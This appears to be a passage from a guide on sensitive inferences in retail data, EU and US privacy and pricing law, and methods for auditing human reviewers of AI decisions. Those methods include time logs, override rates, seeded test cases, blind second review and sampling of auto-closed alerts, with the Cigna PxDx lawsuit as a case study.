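Suppose a retailer has 100,000 customers, of whom 2% are pregnant. Its software puts 1,000 customers in cluster 14, and 30% of them are pregnant.

| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total | Share pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In cluster 14 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Other customers | 1,700 | 97,300 | 99,000 | 1.7% |
| All customers | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 2% |

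Learning that a customer is in the cluster raises the probability that she is pregnant from 2% to 30%, even if nobody at the company has typed the word "pregnant". Baby offers sent to the cluster would also reach the 700 of its 1,000 members who are not pregnant. The offers could still do harm, since some of the 700 may be trying to conceive.

The ratio can mislead a reviewer who looks at nothing else. For a disease that affects one customer in 10,000, a fifteenfold increase still leaves a probability of only 0.15%. If 40% of customers follow a religion and 95% of a segment do, the ratio is less than 2.4, but membership of the segment almost reveals a customer's religion. A retailer could block any segment in which a sensitive fact is true of at least 10% of members and is at least twice as common as among customers in general. Both limits are placeholders, and the 10% limit should be lower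 for facts that could put someone in danger.

The retailer usually doesn't know who is pregnant, so it has to estimate the 30%. It could ask about pregnancy in an optional survey of customers from every segment, since asking only cluster 14 would itself be intrusive. If 200 members of the cluster answered and 60 said yes, the 95% interval would be about 24% to 36%, or 12 to 18 times the overall rate. The reviewer doesn't need a survey when the segment's meaning is obvious, as it is when the segment stands out for buying pregnancy tests and folic acid.

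Removing one product from the data may achieve little, because the others carry much of the same information. The reviewer should test the segment again after any such change. Her record might read:

> Cluster 14 contains 1,000 customers who often buy unscented lotion and mineral supplements. In our survey, 30% of its members were pregnant, compared with 2% of all customers. Customers would not expect us to infer from their purchases that they may be pregnant. The marketing team may not use the cluster for offers, prices or search results, but it may invite all customers to join a baby club. J. Mensah, head of privacy, will review this decision if the software or its data change.

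### When a purchase counts as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveal a person's health, religion, ethnic origin or certain other sensitive facts unless an exception applies. Pregnancy counts as health information. Money trouble isn't on the list, so only the GDPR's general rules protect a customer whose purchases suggest that she is in debt, although exploiting it can do just as much harm.

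The leading case on purchases is *ND v DR* (2024), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the EU known as Lindenapotheke. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon. A rival sued him, arguing that he needed customers' consent to process data about their health. The court held that a customer's name, address and order are health data because someone could deduce from them what is wrong with her. This applies even if the medicine needs no prescription and is only probably for the customer.

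Under this reasoning, the prohibition applies whether or not the deduction is correct, and whether or not the company wanted to make it. A retailer therefore could not defend an unlabelled segment such as cluster 14 just by pointing out that most of its members were not pregnant, or that nobody had set out to find those who were.

The ruling's reach beyond medicines is less clear. The court set no minimum probability, and almost any basket of groceries suggests something about the buyer's diet. If every such hint counted, supermarkets would need explicit consent for nearly all their sales records, a result courts may be reluctant to accept. Cluster 14 is riskier because the software has already combined the purchases into a group that strongly suggests pregnancy.

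According to the CJEU's press release (2024), the seller must explain the processing clearly and request explicit consent. The judgment also allows processing that is necessary to provide healthcare under the law or a contract with a health professional. That might cover supplying the medicine, but it would hardly cover choosing future coupons.

The court also ruled that EU countries may let competitors sue over such breaches. This could help enforcement, because a rival pharmacist can spot a missing consent box that most customers would ignore. The German Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in March 2025 and found against the pharmacist.

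### Objections and impact assessments

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a customer can object at any time, without giving a reason, to a company's use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The company must then stop. If it profiles her for another purpose on the basis of its own legitimate interests, she has to give reasons connected with her situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. She can only object to profiling she knows about, so an inference is hard to challenge when the company mixes the advertisements based on it with unrelated ones, such as advertisements for lawnmowers.

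Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to pose a high risk, such as large-scale use of sensitive data, so the check does not depend on customers noticing a problem. The company must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and review the assessment when the risk changes, which can easily happen when it adds a data source. The GDPR does not require a named person to approve the assessment, so the retailer has to add that step itself.

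### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act adds rules for online platforms, which publish content or offers from other people. Platforms include marketplaces with outside sellers but not shops that sell only their own stock. The first three rules below exempt most businesses with fewer than 50 employees and turnover of no more than €10 million.

| Rule | Who it covers |
|---|---|
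| No advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data | Online platforms |
| No advertisements based on profiling for users who the platform is reasonably certain are minors | Online platforms |
| An explanation of the main factors behind recommendations | Online platforms |
| At least one option for recommendations without profiling | Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

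The first rule has no exception for consent. Together with the Lindenapotheke ruling, it probably stops a marketplace from using a customer's order for hay-fever tablets to choose which advertisements to show her, even if she has agreed.

For this purpose, an advertisement is something that someone pays the platform to promote. If the marketplace recommends a nasal spray without being paid to, the ban does not apply, but the marketplace still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for using her order. The reviewer must therefore find out which positions on the page are for sale.

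The option without profiling could rank products by price or popularity, for example. It is useful to shoppers, and a reviewer can compare its ranking with the profiled one for the same search to see whether profiling moves expensive products towards the top for some customers.

### California's purpose limitation and risk assessments

California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, does not expressly ban personalised prices. But its purpose limitation lets businesses use personal data only in ways compatible with the context in which they collected the data. As Fisher Phillips' *California Takes Aim at Surveillance Pricing* (2026) explains, someone who buys a physical product online expects the shop to use her name and address. She has much less reason to expect the shop to use her address to estimate how much she would pay.

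On 27 January, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigative sweep into surveillance pricing in *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). His department planned to send letters to retailers, grocers and hotels with a significant online presence. The letters ask about policies, disclosures and pricing experiments, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. They also cover data that companies have inferred about customers, according to Reed Smith's *California launches investigative sweep on surveillance pricing to enforce CCPA compliance* (2026). A retailer could answer most of these questions from a current list of its data sources and customer segments. Without one, it would have to reconstruct its segments, some of which the software may since have replaced.

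Paul, Weiss suggests that being open about the use of data may help a business show that customers expected that use. This is plausible for a notice beside the price, but a sentence deep in a privacy policy is weaker evidence because few customers will have read it.

California's privacy agency also requires risk assessments, under the same regulations that define human involvement in automated decisions. A business must complete one before it processes sensitive personal information, such as data about health or ethnic origin, or sells personal data. For processing that began before the rules took effect in January 2026, it has until the end of 2027. The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers. Someone with authority to take part in deciding whether to process the data must review and approve the assessment, and the business must update it within 45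 days of a material change. These rules are closer than the GDPR's to the approval procedure described above, although the approver may be the person who wants to launch the product.

### What the FTC has learned about data used for pricing

The FTC staff's January 2025 findings came from six companies that sell pricing or customer-analysis services: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. These and similar intermediaries in the study worked with at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, device, language settings and past purchases. Some could also record how far the shopper scrolled down a page or how much of a video they watched.

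The staff divided the tools into those that set prices, sort customers into segments or rank products. In one hypothetical example, a pharmacy excludes regular buyers of over-the-counter medicines from a discount because it expects them to buy anyway. The pharmacy has used their health-related purchases against them without raising the listed price. Several companies claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%. The staff did not establish how often shops charged individuals different prices, and some of the companies denied that their tools were meant for this.

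Ferguson (2025) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the commission's outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out the summaries after receiving documents for only a couple of months. The agency he now chairs says the study "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (2026). That criticism is fair regarding what retailers do, since the commission questioned their suppliers. But the summaries can still help a reviewer decide what data to look for.

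Under Ferguson, the agency has returned to the subject with a policy statement proposed in August 2026. CBS News lists the statement's examples of potentially illegal pricing, including a grocer that charges more for milk because it knows a household has several children, and a ride-hailing company that charges more for a trip to hospital because data suggest an emergency. A shop could also break the law by presenting a price as a loyalty discount when it is based on the customer's income or web searches, according to Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026). That article, dated 2 December, still describes the statement as a proposal. The statement does not cover targeted advertising, so it would apply to the pram coupons only if they also changed the price.

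On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and gig workers' pay. They are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the orders are not a finding that anyone broke the law. Each company had 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so no answers were due before mid-December. The FTC also wants to know when employees change or override the systems' results, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes how companies use personal data to set prices*. The answers could provide the first detailed evidence of how much human review these systems receive.

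Several of the companies deny personalising prices. In the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others* (2026), Target denies using personal information to *raise* prices based on who customers are, where they live or when they shop. This does not rule out personalised discounts, which can also depend on sensitive inferences.

### Testing for discrimination without a file of sensitive facts

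The checks in this section encourage a retailer to know less about its customers. Collecting no information about race would protect their privacy, but the retailer could not then test for racial discrimination.

EU law makes the conflict sharper. The CJEU held that an inference can be sensitive data regardless of its accuracy or purpose, so a retailer's estimate of someone's ethnic origin is probably sensitive data even if it is wrong and was made only to check for fairness. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions, but a coupon engine is not high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems. A retailer that wants to rely on the extension would need to check the amendments adopted in June 2026.

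A panel of volunteers avoids this difficulty but is usually small. With 400 volunteers in each of two groups, the earlier six-point gap in discounts would have a margin of error of about six points, so the retailer could not rule out chance. People who distrust the retailer are also less likely to join, and they may have the most reason to complain.

Estimates from surnames and addresses cover nearly everyone, but they give each customer a sensitive label without asking her. A retailer can avoid the labels by calculating the average discount in each neighbourhood and checking whether it falls as the census share of a minority group rises. This would detect software that gives fewer discounts in minority areas, but not software that treats neighbours differently according to their surnames.

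An independent tester, perhaps a university, can keep the sensitive data away from the retailer. Shoppers tell the tester which groups they belong to. The retailer sends the tester its offers under code numbers, and the tester matches them to the groups and returns only totals. In the EU the tester will usually still need consent, so this option alone does not solve the problem of small panels, but it reduces the risk that the marketing team will later use the data.

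Even totals can reveal information about an individual. Suppose the tester reports that 240 of 1,000 people in a group received a discount. A day later, after one customer has closed her account, the tester reports that 239 of 999 did. The retailer now knows that she belonged to the group. The tester should therefore refuse to report on very small groups and limit how often the retailer can repeat a test.

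Most European retailers would probably do best with a panel run by an independent tester, using the neighbourhood comparison as an early warning for customers outside the panel. An American retailer may have more freedom to add individual estimates, but the tester should make and keep them. In either case, the tester should delete individual answers once it has checked the results. A shopper who later complains of discrimination will then be unable to find her own case in the data, though she could still use the totals to show a pattern.

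## Measuring whether the review works

An auditor who opens a closed case will usually find a reviewer's name, a time and the word "approved". The entry would look the same whether the reviewer studied the evidence for ten minutes or approved the case without looking at it. To tell the difference, the auditor needs records of what the reviewer saw and did. The auditor also needs tests of how many AI errors the reviewer catches, because a careful reviewer can still miss most of them. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe.

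### Telling a review from a signature

An auditor can start with the reviewer's written reasons. If the AI recommends refusing a loan because of irregular income and the reviewer writes "irregular income, refuse", she may have copied the AI's reason. If she writes that the bank statements show no salary in March and April, when the applicant was on unpaid leave, she probably read the statements. The auditor can pick 30 cases at random and check whether each reason contains a fact that is in the file but not in the AI's output. A reviewer can ask a chatbot to write such a reason, so the auditor should also check which documents she opened.

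Other warning signs appear only when the auditor compares many cases. A reviewer might give identically worded reasons for hundreds of decisions, or spend the same 40 seconds on a three-page file as on a 50-page one. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove carelessness, since it is reasonable to give the same reasons for alerts that are nearly identical.

The EDPS recommends that outside auditors also examine training, screen design and whether the organisation encourages staff to challenge the system. The auditors will have to interview reviewers, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI because she is afraid to override it may leave the same records as one who agrees because it is right.

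### What to record for each case

| Record | What to store | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | The recommendation, score and warnings as the reviewer saw them, with the software version | Whether the AI was wrong, and whether an update caused the error |
| Evidence shown | The documents available and those the reviewer opened | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Decision and reason | What she decided, the main fact behind it, and whether she saw the recommendation first | Whether she used her own judgement |
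| Time spent | Active time on the case, and whether she decided it alone or in a batch | Whether she had time to read the evidence |
| Later outcome | Repayment, confirmed fraud, a later diagnosis or a successful appeal | Whether the decision was right |

The outcome is the hardest to obtain, and it may arrive late. If a borrower defaults after 14 months, a lender that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months can no longer find out what the reviewer saw. Some of the records needed are not required by law. US banks, for example, don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), but a bank that doesn't record the reasons for these decisions will struggle to measure its analysts' work.

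### The Cigna case

A lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna shows why these records matter. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", a remark repeated in the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

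Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said it used PxDx for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1.2-second figure. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

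The patients say their health plans promised that a medical director would make that decision. Cigna argued that its doctors did make it, because they were using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". As Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains, a judge at this stage considers only whether a claim is plausible. The court took the patients' allegations as true, so it has not found that the doctors worked this way.

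Three of the six patients could not pursue their claims about PxDx because the records did not show that it had been used in their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends the patient and the provider a separate letter after every PxDx denial, and that it had sent none for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence, and the court accepted Cigna's account. If each case file had named the process that produced the decision, the court would not have had to infer it from a missing letter.

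The case is still open. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed that month, the patients had until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, and Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The court's earlier scheduling order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

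### What a time log can and cannot prove

If the average of 1.2 seconds per denial is right, Cigna's doctors cannot have read most of the files. They would have spent 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials. The average would be the same if they had read 1,000 files for six minutes each and denied the other 299,000 unread, so an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a doctor read a particular patient's file. The auditor needs the time spent on each case, and the log should mark batch approvals separately.

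A reviewer's monthly total can be enough to raise suspicion. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) repeats an allegation that one Cigna medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

A quick denial may be correct even if nobody opened the file, for example when a plan covers a test only for certain conditions and the bill lists a different one. But the clinic may have entered the wrong diagnosis code, which a doctor could discover only by reading the file. To learn how often this happens, someone has to read the files for a random sample of denied claims.

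Appeals are a poor substitute for that sample, as in the UnitedHealth case. Axios reports that about 80% of appealed Cigna denials were overturned, but the plaintiffs claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

A long review time is even weaker evidence, because a file may stay open for eight minutes while the reviewer reads it or while she fetches a coffee. The log can also understate her effort, since she may do part of the work elsewhere, for example by phoning the applicant before she opens the file. A time log can only disprove a claim that she read the evidence, and only if the time was too short for anyone to do so.

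### Why the override rate misleads

A reviewer's override rate, the share of recommendations they reject, does not show whether they rejected the right ones. Managers often judge reviewers by this rate because it is easy to calculate, and they may take a rate near zero as a sign of rubber-stamping and a higher one as a sign of care.

For example, a bank's AI might recommend closing 2,000 alerts, 40 of which need an investigation. Suppose the reviewer sends 20 of those 40 to an investigator, along with 29 alerts that the AI was right to close. She has overridden 49 recommendations, or about 2.5%. The bank makes 49 errors instead of the 40 it would have made without her, because she missed 20 of the AI's errors and added 29 of her own.

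She may still be worth having, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. If missing a case that needs investigation costs ten times as much as an unnecessary investigation, the total costs are:

Without review: 40 × 10 = 400

With review: (20 × 10) + (29 × 1) = 229

The review reduces the cost of errors if a missed case costs more than 29 ÷ 20 = 1.45 times as much as an unnecessary investigation. The bank should choose the ratio between these two costs before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager can choose whichever ratio supports the decision they already prefer, such as 2 to keep the review or 1 to drop it.

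The next table compares this reviewer, B, with two others who have exactly the same override rate.

| | AI errors corrected | Correct recommendations overridden | Override rate | Errors left | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 | 400 |
| Reviewer A | 40 | 9 | 2.45% | 9 | 9 |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 29 | 2.45% | 49 | 229 |
| Reviewer C | 0 | 49 | 2.45% | 89 | 449 |

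These costs exclude the reviewer's time. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 reviews take about 667 hours. Reviewer B saves 171 units, where one unit is the cost of an unnecessary investigation. If an investigation takes four hours of similarly paid work, the saving is worth 684 hours, slightly more than the reviews take. If an investigation takes two hours, the reviews cost more than they save, unless the bank has set the cost of a missed case too low.

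An auditor should therefore ask for two other figures, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects and the share of correct ones that she overrides. B corrects 20 of 40 wrong recommendations, or 50%, and overrides 29 of 1,960 correct ones, or about 1.5%. In everyday work, nobody knows which 40 recommendations are wrong, so the bank has to find out by testing.

### Seeded test cases

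A seeded test case is a case with a known answer that the bank places in a reviewer's queue without telling her which one it is. Airport security uses a version called Threat Image Projection. At unpredictable intervals, the software displays a fictional threat in an X-ray image, and the screener learns immediately whether she found it. The EDPS favours the method because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare. The EDPS does not give detection rates, so its description is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it helps.

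A bank can build test cases from old cases whose outcomes it knows. It changes the names and dates, attaches a wrong recommendation and checks that the file is still consistent, because a payslip that no longer matches the bank statements would reveal the test to the reviewer. The wrong recommendations should resemble errors the AI has made. Other test cases should carry correct recommendations, so the bank can also measure how often reviewers override correct ones.

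The system must stop every test decision from taking effect. Otherwise a bank might file a report about a customer who doesn't exist, or a hospital might call a real patient back about someone else's tumour.

A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, her score is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If a team catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. The bank can therefore judge a team within a few weeks but may need months to judge one person fairly.

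Testing also changes what reviewers expect. Adding 20 wrong recommendations to the 2,000 in the example would raise the share of errors from 2% to about 3%. A reviewer who sees more errors may look harder, so her test score could overstate how well she normally does. If the bank punishes reviewers for missing test cases, they may protect themselves by overriding more correct recommendations. The bank should tell reviewers that it uses such tests and what it does with the results.

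The radiology experiments described earlier also used planted errors. They can reveal automation bias, but they don't measure how often a hospital's own radiologists miss the AI's errors in everyday work. Compliance work resembles airport screening even less than radiology does. A screener looks at an image for seconds, while an analyst may spend 20 minutes on an account's history. A bank should measure its analysts on its own cases instead of using a detection rate from radiology or airport screening.

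### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague can settle the case without knowing who made which decision. Unlike seeded tests, this method uses real cases, so nobody has to guess which errors the AI will make.

It can also give an estimate of the errors that both reviewers missed. Imagine that two reviewers examine the same 1,000 recommendations. The first finds ten errors and the second finds 12, including eight that the first also found. The first reviewer therefore caught eight of the second's 12, or two-thirds. If she catches two-thirds of all errors, her ten imply a total of 15:

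10 × 12 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so about one remains. This estimate assumes that errors one reviewer misses are no harder than usual for the other to find. Some errors are hard for everyone, so the true number is probably higher. For example, if the file omits a customer's second account, both reviewers may reach the same wrong conclusion.

A bank can use a similar method to measure how much the recommendation influences the reviewer. Wang and Baiocchi note that software can record its recommendations without showing them to reviewers. If reviewers agree with the AI in 98% of cases when they see its recommendation and in 90% of similar cases when they don't, the eight-point difference is probably due to seeing it. The bank then has to check whether the additional agreement was mostly with correct or wrong recommendations.

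### Sampling the cases that the AI closed

Neither method covers alerts that the AI closes without review. The bank has to have someone examine a random sample of these. If the sample contains no errors, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that result.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small values of p, that gives:

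p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The bank in the earlier example automatically closes 6,000 alerts a month. If an analyst examines 300 of them and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. That result is still consistent with up to about 60 missed cases a month.

In that example, the bank expected 12 missed cases among the 6,000. If there were exactly 12, a sample of 300 would include none of them about 54% of the time, so finding none would hardly test the bank's estimate. To bring the limit down to 12, the bank would need to find no missed cases in a sample of about 1,500 by the rule of three, or about 1,300 if it allows for the sample being a large part of the total. Examining 1,500 alerts for 20 minutes each would take 500 of the 2,000 hours that automatic closure saves each month. The bank could instead examine 300 a month for five months, but it could combine the results only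 if the software and the customers' behaviour had stayed much the same.

The rule applies only when the sample has no errors. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 95 missed cases. The rule also assumes that the analyst recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the limit after a clean sample doubles from 60 missed cases to 120. The bank can check how well she recognises errors by adding a few seeded cases to the sample.

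The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system has low confidence. This helps a bank find more errors, but the bank cannot treat the error rate in that sample as the rate for all closed alerts. The simplest solution is to keep one random sample for estimating the error rate and a separate, targeted sample for finding problems. Samples of this size are usually too small to reveal unequal treatment, so the bank needs separate tests to compare groups.

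### When to retrain, redesign or withdraw

The right response depends on who misses the errors and under what conditions.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses seeded errors that her colleagues catch | Skill or attention | Retrain her |
| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error | The file or screen hides the evidence | Change what they see |
| Reviewers catch errors in an unhurried test but not in the normal queue | Workload | Add reviewers or send them fewer cases |
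| Reviewers catch errors only when they can't see the AI's recommendation | Automation bias | Have them judge first |
| Reviewers override many correct recommendations | Unclear criteria or fear of blame | Clarify the criteria and examine the overrides |
| Errors still cost more than under the previous process after these changes | The system is unsuitable for the task | Withdraw it |

Retraining is usually cheap and leaves the system unchanged, and it can work when the problem is the reviewer's skill. The EDPS cites research showing that direct exposure to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias, so the training should include the AI's real mistakes. But if 12 of 15 reviewers miss the same error, the firm probably has a design problem. When someone misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask not only why that person failed to act, but also why the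 system produced more alerts than people could manage.

A firm should decide in advance how many errors would lead it to withdraw an AI system. Suppose the bank can accept 12 missed cases a month, and a random sample of 300 closed alerts contains four of them. The best estimate for all 6,000 is 80, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 200. Even the low end is nearly twice the bank's limit, so it should stop closing alerts automatically rather than wait for a larger sample. For more serious errors, such as an AI tool marking a scan as normal despite an obvious brain haemorrhage, a single case may be enough for the hospital to suspend the system while it investigates.

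Withdrawing the system does not correct its past errors. If the software had missed about 80 cases a month for six months, the bank would have closed alerts on roughly 480 customers it should have investigated. The bank should reopen past alerts that resemble the four in the sample and have analysts examine those first.
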